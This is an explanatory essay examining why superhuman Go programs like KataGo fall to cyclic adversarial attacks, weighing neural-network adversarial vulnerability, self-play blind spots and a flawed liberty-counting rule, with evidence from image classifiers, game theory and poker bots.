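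Another of their experiments bears on the claim that average performance hides failures that are easy to trigger. They took a simpler network that can solve the problem exactly and started it from weights that made no errors. As training continued, its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, so training for average performance had made a perfect classifier vulnerable to attack.

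But from an ordinary start, the same simple network learned to classify every point correctly when it had enough data, though a million examples were not enough. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data. High dimensions make small error rates dangerous, but they don't make errors inevitable. The theorem also applies only to spheres, and photographs or Go positions may not have the same geometry.

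### Too little data for robust learning

Schmidt and colleagues studied how much more data robust learning requires. In their simplest model, the two classes are overlapping clouds of points around opposite centres, with the overlap set so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If the classifier must also withstand an attacker who can change each input value by up to a fixed amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Going from 100 input values to 10,000 therefore requires about ten times as many examples. They proved that no learning method can do much better.

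Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, showed a similar gap. They trained a network on attacked images until it classified nearly all of its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, it classified 87% correctly without an attack and 47% with one, so much of its resistance to attack did not carry over from the training images.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every input is either fully on or fully off, much like the pixels of a handwritten digit. Rounding each input to the nearer value before classifying it removes the need for extra examples, because rounding erases small changes. So two problems can be equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense but differ greatly in how hard they are to learn robustly.

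The result for overlapping clouds covers every learning method, and the linear theory applies even to models with no hidden layers. If either explains adversarial vulnerability, the weakness would belong to a much larger class of learning systems than deep networks.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns in images that predict the label well but that people neither notice nor use. Training only for accuracy does nothing to stop a network from using these patterns. This differs from the explanations so far, which treat adversarial examples as mistakes that better training could in principle remove.

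They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, in the way that lowers y · f(x) most. Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust, and an attacker can exploit them to make the network misclassify images.

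To show that such features exist, they slightly altered each CIFAR-10 photograph so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that wrong class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

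When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The network must have learned to recognize classes such as cats from changes that people can't see.

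The researchers also did the reverse, building a dataset that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they accept that some network designs may be unable to learn the non-robust features, but maintain that the vulnerability can't be fully separated from the data.

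This theory also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises six comments on the work published in the online journal Distill. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the result of the mislabelling experiment, and the debate then turned to what it proves.

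Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple classifier on robust features alone, and it reached 23.5% accuracy from the randomly labelled set, so some of that set's result comes from visible features. The classifier reached only 6.8% from the set with consistent wrong labels, which is worse than guessing. Visible features therefore don't explain the 43.7% result, which makes it the better evidence for the theory.

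Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. He searched for changes to images that fooled one network while leaving ten others unaffected. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Changes found in the standard way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he trained a network on the altered images with the wrong labels, it labelled only 2.5% of real images correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the wrong label that their class had carried in training, because it had learned from the visible features rather than from the changes.

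Nakkiran also built a dataset of nearly all-black and all-white images, which a simple rule can classify robustly, and gave a tenth of the images the wrong label. When a network was trained until it had memorised even the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. A network whose training was stopped early was robust.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their theory, because the changes that did not transfer to other networks also taught a new network no useful non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes such features from "adversarial bugs", its term for blind spots in one particular set of weights.

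*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the disagreement as whether training is "too smart", because it finds real patterns that people overlook, or "too dumb", because it learns a function that is right almost everywhere but wrong in the gaps. Nakkiran's experiments suggest that both happen. So even for image classifiers, adversarial examples probably don't all have the same cause.

### Concepts that share neurons

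More recent work looks for a cause in how networks store information. A layer with 500 neurons can represent far more than 500 concepts if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons rather than a single one. Researchers call this superposition. The combinations overlap, however, so activating one concept slightly activates others.

Ordinary inputs contain few concepts at once, so the overlap does little harm. Suppose that "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other concepts. An image that activates one of them at strength 0.1 adds 0.01 to "cat". An attacker who activates all 100 at that strength adds 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear theory, applied inside the network.

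Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks where they could control how much features overlapped. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed when every class had room for its own separate direction, but attacks succeeded when the classes had to share that room. The successful attacks changed the input in ways that closely matched what the researchers had calculated from the overlaps.

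The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points learned different arrangements of concepts, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and the transfer rate rose to 98%.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 network's ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how attacks affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They measured this on successful attacks, so the network was evidently still vulnerable with ten dimensions, even though overlap explained little. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

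Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training these models on attacks reduced superposition. Versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that were trained to resist attacks also seemed to have less superposition, by an indirect measure. Nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a network of that size, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

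### What the theories predict for agents

Researchers developed these theories for classifiers, but a policy head is a kind of classifier whose labels are moves, and a value head outputs a score. If an attacker can alter the agent's observations, all the theories imply that attacks are likely to be easy, at least when the input consists of many numbers that can change slightly, such as the pixel values of a game screen. Attacks on Atari agents fit this prediction.

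The prediction applies less directly to an opponent who can only make legal moves. A Go player can't make a stone slightly darker, but can choose among many move sequences. With 200 legal moves a turn, there are 320 billion ways to choose five moves. If the program misjudged one in a billion of the resulting positions, about 320 of those sequences would end in a misjudged position. This argument resembles Gilmer and colleagues' result, but it isn't a proof, because the program's replies limit which positions the attacker can reach, errors may cluster in positions that are hard to reach, and search may correct them.

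If networks fail because they learn similar features from similar data, attacks should transfer between agents that learned the same game, while attacks that exploit the kind of bug Nakkiran describes should not. A high transfer rate would be evidence for shared features, but a low one could also mean that the attacker had tuned its moves too closely to one victim.

The theories also give reasons to expect defences to generalise poorly. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new images. An agent trained against known attacks might likewise learn to resist those but lose to a variation. On the account of Ilyas and colleagues, training on attacks discourages a network from using the patterns that those attacks can reverse, but not other patterns that a different attack could exploit.

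The explanations differ on how much scale should help. On the geometric account, networks should become more robust as they improve, but very slowly. Schmidt and colleagues' result implies that enough data can solve the problem, at least where a robust classifier exists. If networks are vulnerable because they use real but fragile patterns, more data alone may not help, since the patterns remain predictive. Under the superposition account, extra neurons should help only if the network doesn't use them to store more concepts. Slow gains from scale would therefore fit several of these explanations without showing which is right.

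Attacks that take little compute and defences that work poorly could also have causes other than a weakness shared with image classifiers. For example, the agent may never have practised a certain kind of position.

### How well the Go attack fits

The most obvious difference is the size of the change. The cyclic attack builds an unusual position over more than a hundred moves, rather than making thousands of tiny changes to a normal one. The linear calculation depends on shifting every input slightly, which has no direct counterpart in legal play because a stone is either on a point or not. Schmidt and colleagues' analysis of on-or-off inputs suggests that small changes should be easier to resist in a game like Go.

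Defenders of the general view can reply that the broad definition of an adversarial example doesn't require a small change. Attacks on language systems resemble the Go attack more than the panda example does. Adding a plainly visible but irrelevant sentence to a paragraph can mislead a question-answering system. But a shared definition doesn't show that the causes are the same, and the linear theory explains only some of these failures.

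Go programs do have a weakness closer to the original kind. Wang and colleagues describe work by Lan and colleagues (2022), who added two stones to a board and made KataGo play badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions a move. The stones hardly changed the winning chances KataGo estimated when it searched 800 positions, so they had not made the position much better or worse. Wang and colleagues object that the altered input is unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. This objection matters more for security than for the question of cause, because the result still suggests that the network makes errors close to positions it handles well.

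People can also understand and copy the cyclic attack, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. But that incomprehensibility may result from how researchers study images. If an attacker is allowed to make only changes that people can't see, whatever the attacker exploits will also be hard for people to see. A Go attacker has no such limit, and everyone can see the stones. The formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't mention human understanding. The signs that KataGo uses to judge a large group safe are useful but not robust, because they predict the group's survival in ordinary games but an opponent can create positions where they don't.

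This definition fits a little too easily, because almost any rule of thumb that an opponent can exploit would meet it. Nakkiran made a similar complaint about images, arguing that every dataset has non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. In another of the Distill comments, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treat non-robust features as a special case of models relying on superficial correlations. That description covers Go, but it also covers many failures that nobody would call adversarial examples, and it doesn't predict which correlations KataGo will rely on.

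Search is a harder problem for the analogy, because an image classifier answers in one pass without looking ahead. If KataGo's errors were isolated, search should usually correct them, because it evaluates thousands of related positions and most of those evaluations would be right. The cyclic attack still works at ten million visits, so the network must misjudge a whole family of positions in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where wrong answers extended over broad regions and combining twelve networks gave little protection. This similarity counts against treating the cyclic weakness as one of Nakkiran's isolated bugs, but it doesn't explain why the misjudged positions contain rings.

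The best support from Go for the general view is that an attack on one program can also work on others. The trained attacker beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. These rates are well below the 52.1% that Nakkiran measured for standard attacks on images, but transfer between image networks can be just as low when an attack is only just strong enough to fool its original target. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. The smallest changes that fooled one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes without altering their direction, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

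Kellin Pelrine's hand-played version of the cyclic attack likewise did much better against Leela Zero than the trained attacker had. The comparison with images is loose, because the image figures are for single answers and the Go figures are for whole games, but in both cases the attack fitted most closely to one victim transferred worst to others.

A weakness that Go programs share may not extend to all neural networks. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned the same game by playing against themselves, and they choose moves with the same kind of search. Their shared failure could come from a general property of neural networks or from learning through self-play.

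## The view that the weakness comes from self-play

One explanation of the Go programs' shared failure comes from game theory and doesn't depend on their use of neural networks. Any player who isn't perfect makes a mistake somewhere, and an opponent who finds it can exploit it. Self-play corrects the mistakes that come up in a program's own games, because they lead to losses, but it doesn't correct the rest. On this view, a program trained by self-play would have the same weakness even if it looked up its moves in a table.

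Perfect play here means playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably reach such an equilibrium. KataGo did not reach one, so its training must differ from the ideal in some way that matters.

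### How idealised self-play approaches equilibrium

The classic version is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949 as a way for computers to solve zero-sum games, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). In each round, each player treats how often the opponent has chosen each option so far as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best reply to it.

Suppose two players do this in rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock, and they break ties between equally good replies in the order rock, paper, scissors. Since the record contains only rock, both switch to paper. They keep playing paper until the record contains so much of it that scissors is the better reply, and later they switch from scissors back to rock. The runs get longer: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on.

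| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 33 | 0.07 |

After 100 rounds, the best reply to the average is paper, which would win 40 times in 100 and lose 33 times. The average therefore gets safer over time, but the players' current behaviour does not, because at any moment each player is repeating a single option, and any single option has an exploitability of 1.

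Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the exploitability of the average strategy in fictitious play falls to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, including Go. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) describes the average in rock-paper-scissors as spiralling slowly in towards the equilibrium. The method works because each player checks every possible reply in every round. If the average has a weakness, the opponent finds it at once and exploits it until the average has changed enough that another reply is better. The theorem needs the zero-sum condition, since Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never converges.

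But the theorem guarantees very little about speed. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed a game for every whole number k from 2 up, with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player. After t rounds, the combined exploitability of the two averages is proportional to 1/t^(1/k), so convergence is slower for larger k. Reducing exploitability to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds when k = 2, the same rate as in rock-paper-scissors, and 10,000 times as many when k = 4, which needs only 20 options per player.

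In a game with many moves, an "option" is a plan that covers every situation. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, put the number of different plans for noughts and crosses above 10^567. Go may be much easier to learn than these specially built games, but a proof that training eventually converges is not evidence that a Go program is close to equilibrium after any practical amount of training.

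### What practical training leaves out

*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapts fictitious play to machine learning and shows which conditions the guarantee needs. The players must average over their past strategies. Their replies can be approximate, but the errors must shrink towards zero as training continues. The players must also explore enough of the game to find good replies. Programs like KataGo meet none of these conditions in full.

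The lack of averaging is the easiest to see, because KataGo plays from its newest network rather than a mixture of all its earlier ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) tested how much averaging matters in Leduc poker, the toy game small enough for exact measurement. They trained one agent by self-play with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. A second agent had an extra network that learned to imitate the agent's average past behaviour, and played mostly from that network. The second agent came close to equilibrium, with an exploitability of 0.06, while the DQN agent remained highly exploitable.

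Both agents used deep networks, so the experiment shows that the training procedure alone can make a large difference. But averaging the DQN agent's behaviour after the fact was not enough, because that average did not approach equilibrium either. The researchers blamed the narrow range of situations that the agent's own play produced.

Averaging should matter less in Go than in poker. A poker player has to vary their play to hide their cards, but in Go both sides see everything, so a perfect player can always make the same move in a given position. Heinrich and Silver note that in finite games of this kind, repeatedly taking the exact best reply to the latest strategy reaches equilibrium, as long as the calculation covers every position. The first round of replies is correct in every position one move from the end. The second is also correct two moves from the end, because the replies that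 follow are now correct, and so on back to the opening.

But this argument holds only if the program learns from every position, and Go has around 10^170 of them. In practice, a program learns only from the positions reached in its own games and those added by a little random variation. Heinrich and colleagues remark that a strategy's behaviour is arbitrary in situations it never visits.

Inexact replies seem to be a smaller problem, at least in small games. Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the calculation of best replies in fictitious play. More errors led to worse play, but play kept improving at every error rate they tried. However, the calculation still covered the whole game, and random errors are a much milder flaw than never examining part of it.

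### A mistake that self-play never reaches

A small game shows how such a gap can persist. The first player can settle, which ends the game in a draw, or attack. If the first player attacks, the second has two possible replies, one that wins and one that loses.

Suppose a program plays both sides. When it moves first, it settles because it estimates that attacking loses. That estimate is correct, since a good opponent would choose the winning answer. The program's only mistake is that it would choose the losing answer if it moved second and faced an attack.

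In self-play, every game is a draw, and the program correctly predicts this every time, so no measure available during training shows a problem. But an opponent who moves first can win every game by attacking. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0, the program's exploitability when it moves second is 1, the maximum.

Random exploration would solve the problem in a game this small. If the program attacked in 1% of its training games, it would soon learn the right answer. But suppose an attack took five moves in a row that all looked bad, and the program tried each of them 1% of the time. The chance of seeing the whole attack in a given game would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Even over 100 million training games, the chance of seeing it at least once would be only about 1%.

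Nothing in this example depends on a neural network. It also shows why self-play can miss a weakness that a dedicated attacker finds. Wang and colleagues reasoned that KataGo's training would already have removed most of the easily discovered exploits. However, a copy of KataGo avoids moves that would lose to good play, so it would not normally try the cyclic attack, which takes over a hundred moves and would fail against a competent amateur.

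### Cycles, and whether they shrink with skill

Self-play can also cycle without improving. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that it relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor is better in general. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that always switches to whatever beats its last choice goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without improving.

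Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the results between any set of agents split into a part that follows a ranking and a part that consists of cycles. Let r(v, w) be agent v's chance of beating agent w, minus one half. Then

r(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here f is an agent's rating, its average result when all opponents count equally. The remainder c is the cyclic part, which averages zero for every agent. When c is zero everywhere, the ratings determine every result and self-play works well. When all the ratings are equal, no agent is better overall than any other.

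If KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the cyclic attacker, and the attacker always beats KataGo, then all three get the same rating and the results are entirely cyclic. If 97 more ordinary players join, all of whom lose to KataGo and beat the attacker, KataGo's rating rises close to the maximum and the attacker's falls close to the minimum. The ratings then predict that KataGo will easily beat the attacker, and its loss is one strange result among 4,950 pairings.

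How cyclic a game looks therefore depends heavily on which players are in the sample. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that seems simply worse than the others may belong to a cycle only partly included in the sample.

They also compared four training methods on two games with strong cycles, and self-play did worst in both. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and tries to have the most coins in as many areas as possible. When the researchers counted every version self-play had produced instead of only the last, self-play slightly beat two of the other three methods. At least in that game, much of the problem was that self-play discards its earlier strategies.

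Czarnecki and colleagues argue that such cycles become less important as players improve. They compare a game to a spinning top, in which height stands for a strategy's strength and width for the number of cycles at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, widest among fairly weak strategies, and narrower again towards perfect play.

They proved that the wide part for Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first identifies itself with a code of stones on its own half of the board. The players then follow a script that decides which of them wins. No person would play like this, and the strategies are weak, as the theory predicts.

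The evidence for the narrow upper part comes from experiments, not proof. For most of the games they studied, the researchers generated about 1,000 players from standard tree-search programs, varying the amount of search and the random choices. The cycles were largest among players of middling strength and smaller among stronger ones. For Go, they used 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and even on the 3 × 3 board there were some cycles among the strongest players.

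Read simply, this claim implies that only a stronger player should be able to beat a superhuman program reliably. The Go attack contradicts this, because the attacker beats a superhuman program but loses to a novice, who in turn loses to the program. The spinning top would lead one to expect the players in such a cycle to be similar in strength.

The strictest version of the theory sorts strategies into layers, with everything in a higher layer beating everything in a lower one. KataGo, the amateur and the attacker beat one another in a cycle, so they must share a layer. Otherwise one of them would lose to a player in a lower layer. A defender can save the theory by accepting this and saying that KataGo is not near the top. But "near the top" then means hard to exploit instead of better than every human, and the theory gives no reason to trust a program just because it is superhuman.

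Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version, which compares whole groups of strategies and allows a weak individual strategy to beat a strong one, so the Go attack doesn't refute it. Their experiments could not have revealed the attack, because their boards were far too small for it and none of the Go players they sampled had trained to exploit a particular opponent. They warned that a learning algorithm aimed at beating certain opponents may find very weak strategies that succeed, and they mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. They suspected that cycles cause more trouble for algorithms than for people.

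### Exploitable players without deep networks

Poker gives the best evidence that strong play and high exploitability can go together without deep learning. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the program Polaris defeated professionals in 2008. Its exploitability was harder to establish. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method for measuring exploitability that can often avoid searching the whole game tree.

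Lecture slides from Swarthmore College put Polaris's exploitability at roughly a quarter of a big bet per game, several times what good human players win from one another. Heinrich and Silver give 0.04 to 0.06 big blinds a hand as typical winnings for experts in high-stakes online games, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is far too large for an exact answer. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built a simple opponent that gives a lower bound. It works as follows:

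1. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it asks how often the program would have acted that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities.
3. It chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards.

This opponent has access to the program's exact strategy, which is a great advantage, but it plans far less than a good player does. Even so, its results showed that the leading programs were exploitable for several big blinds a hand. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds, so every program tested was more exploitable than one that always folds. Yet in that year's computer poker championship, the margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. As in Go, results against ordinary opponents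 were almost no guide to the worst case.

These programs show that a strong player can lose badly to a crude opponent even without a deep network. They are weaker evidence that self-play causes the weakness. Their designers shrank the game to a manageable size by allowing only a few bet sizes and treating similar hands as identical, then approximated an equilibrium of the smaller game. Lisý and Bowling found that merging hands caused considerably more of the exploitability than restricting bets did. The programs failed because they treated different situations as the same, which could happen however well they had learned to play the smaller game.

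Limit hold'em gives clearer support to the self-play view. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved it, using 11 terabytes of storage and more than 900 years of processor time. Its method, counterfactual regret minimization, is a form of self-play. So self-play can produce an almost unexploitable player when the game is small enough to cover thoroughly. Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, whereas the no-limit version in the championship has more than 10^160, which is much closer to Go.

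People are exploitable too. Czarnecki and colleagues note that human rock-paper-scissors players can't choose at random, and that opponents can study their past games for habits. Nobody has found a novice-level trick that reliably beats Go professionals, but researchers can't search for one by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy of a professional. A person who loses to a strange plan will also probably watch for it next time.

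### What the view leaves unexplained

The attacker's weakness as a Go player is consistent with the self-play view. In the small game above, the opponent needs to know only one winning move and could otherwise play badly. Similarly, if KataGo is prone to a serious mistake that goes unpunished in self-play, an attacker can beat it by learning little more than how to lead it into that mistake.

Self-play explains less well how the attacker found the weakness. An attacker that starts from random play also has to explore, and a single mistake at the end of a long series of unlikely moves would be almost as hard for it to find as for the program. Training against weaker versions first helps only if they share the mistake or a similar one. The cyclic attacker learned in stages, trapping large groups of various kinds before it settled on rings. It could do this because KataGo misjudged a large family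 of related positions. Self-play can explain why those errors persisted, but not why so many of them occurred in similar positions.

Unfamiliar positions are also not enough to make KataGo fail. Its training reached almost none of the possible Go positions, and a game against an amateur is soon full of moves that no copy of KataGo would choose. KataGo still wins because its network, unlike a lookup table, can apply what it learned to similar positions. Any full explanation therefore has to cover why the network handles most new positions well but a few so badly. One proposal is that it learned a rule for judging groups that fails on rare shapes such as rings.

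Tseng and colleagues favour self-play as a likely cause, partly by elimination. After their transformer program also lost to cyclic attacks, they suggested that a program that plays only against an equal that reasons the same way may stop exploring and get stuck with a faulty way of judging groups. But their program was also a deep network trained by self-play, so its failure doesn't show whether self-play or deep learning is the cause, and they accept that the weakness may come from deep learning more generally.

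They also describe work by Wu and colleagues (2024) that is harder to reconcile with the self-play view. That team trained a network, part convolutional and part transformer, to imitate games by people and other programs instead of having it play itself. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable. It may have copied the weakness from the programs whose games it trained on. Or any collection of ordinary games might produce the same weakness, in which case the cause would be the lack of cyclic positions in the data rather than self-play itself.

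There is also some evidence against the idea that Go programs cycle between strategies. Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, and each new version of the network generally still beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. This was probably helped by the network's training data, which still included those rounds. But the network remained vulnerable to new variations on the old attacks. This fits the example of the unreached position much better than it fits rock-paper-scissors.

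The view's most serious limit is that it covers only systems trained by self-play. Image classifiers train without an opponent, yet they fail under attack. Atari agents that learned alone also fail when an attacker alters their observations. A supporter could broaden the claim to say that all these systems fail on inputs their training didn't cover. However, the altered panda image is almost identical to a photograph that the network labels correctly, so "not covered" would have to mean something very different for images than for rings of stones in Go. The broader claim is also hard to distinguish from the general view that training for average performance leaves rare errors uncorrected.

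Self-play could still cause the failure in Go even if something else causes the failures in image recognition. If so, agents that train against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that aim directly at equilibrium, should be much harder to exploit than equally strong agents trained by ordinary self-play. The view that the weakness is a general property of neural networks gives no particular reason to expect that difference.

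## The view that the programs learned a rule that fails in rare positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks its network learned a way of counting liberties that works for almost every group in normal play but fails for groups that form a ring. Such groups are so rare in self-play that training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu's account would explain why KataGo's errors occur in such similar positions, which the self-play view does not. He is more than 70% confident that it is broadly right.

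### How a count can go wrong on a ring

Liberties matter most in a capturing race, in which two groups have trapped each other and the one that runs out of liberties first is captured. In a cyclic attack, the ring is in such a race with the attacker's stones. A program that overestimates the ring's liberties will evaluate the ring as safe and leave it undefended.

According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which describes KataGo's design, the network's input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. The network has to compute larger liberty counts itself.

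A convolutional network does this over many layers. Each layer updates every point using only the 3 × 3 block around it, so information travels one point per layer. Wu compares the process to a game of telephone. An obvious way to count is for each stone to add its own liberties to the number arriving from one side and pass the total on to the other. If a count of 3 arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty, it passes 4 to the west.

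The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from inside KataGo. A group has 16 stones, each touching one liberty that no other stone in the group touches, so the correct count is 16. In every round, each stone passes to each side its own liberty plus the number it received from the other side in the previous round. Its estimate for the whole group is its own liberty plus the latest numbers from both sides.

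| Rounds | Estimate at the end of a chain | Estimate anywhere on a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 15 | 16 | 31 |
| 20 | 16 | 41 |

The estimate for a chain stops at the right answer because there are no more stones past its ends. The method also works for groups that branch like a tree, where there is only one route between any two stones, so each stone counts each liberty once. A ring has no ends, so the count keeps growing. By round 8, each stone has counted the liberty on the far side twice, once from each direction, and by round 15 it has counted every liberty except its own twice. After that, it starts counting its own liberty again.

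The same thing happens when the attacker has filled most of the liberties. If the ring has only 5 left, the method gives 9 or 10 after 15 rounds. A player whose group has 10 liberties can ignore threats that would kill a group with 5.

To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which part of the ring it had already counted. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. It would also rarely help, since he estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The network handles small rings correctly, such as the stones around a single empty point, because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape.

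KataGo may be misjudging what a low liberty count means for a ring, as well as miscounting the liberties. It often puts its chance of winning at over 99% until about a move before it loses the ring. By then the ring usually has so few liberties that the input itself should mark the shortage.

### Breaking the ring

Some of the best evidence for Wu's account comes from positions he edited. When he changed ring positions so that the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves but still surrounded the group inside, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner group. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions, and all three misjudged them badly. So Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share the weakness, although the trained attacker rarely beat them.

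Wang and colleagues made similar edits under tighter control. They prepared three pairs of positions, one made by hand, one from a human's game against KataGo and one based on a game by the trained attacker. Within each pair, they either swapped the colours of one or two stones or moved a stone by one point. This closed or opened the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged, and changed the score by at most one point. In the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

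The researchers then compared the activations, the numbers a network's units output, in nine versions of the network on the same ring position. Two of the versions had trained on rings. The KataGo network they studied has about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid with one number for every point on the board. The early layers hardly differed between versions. The retrained versions began to diverge clearly around layer 16 and more sharply from about layer 21.

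At layer 26, two channels differed across the whole board between the original network and the latest retrained version. The same two channels stood out when the researchers compared a closed ring with a broken one in the original network. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control pair, where the ring was already broken and moving a nearby stone did not affect it.

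These results show that the network responds internally to whether the ring is closed, but not that it counts liberties, let alone counts them twice. A channel that changes over the whole board could reflect a consequence of the error, such as which side is ahead. Wang and colleagues also caution that layer 26 may not be where the problem starts, since the retrained networks diverge in earlier layers.

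Later research on how Go networks work internally hasn't settled the question. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studied how Leela Zero evaluates ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, and identified a very small set of components that cause its evaluation. The post leaves open whether a liberty-counting mechanism explains the cyclic attack. A comment on the post mentions Wu's hypothesis but gives no measurements of a circuit.

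*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) extracted patterns of stones that affect a network's evaluation and showed them to professional players. The players recognised some but were confused by others, including two similar trios of stones, one of which shifted the evaluation towards White and the other towards Black. So a Go network may use rules that no player would state, and these may be less tidy than Wu's counting method. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, cites evidence that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules instead of a general algorithm. KataGo might likewise judge groups using several rough rules, all of which fail on rings.

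Wu's account also implies that more data should help. In December 2022, he began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. KataGo later used such positions in a few tenths of a percent of games. Within about two months, the network's predictions for many ring positions had changed greatly and were still improving, though some kinds of ring were harder to learn.

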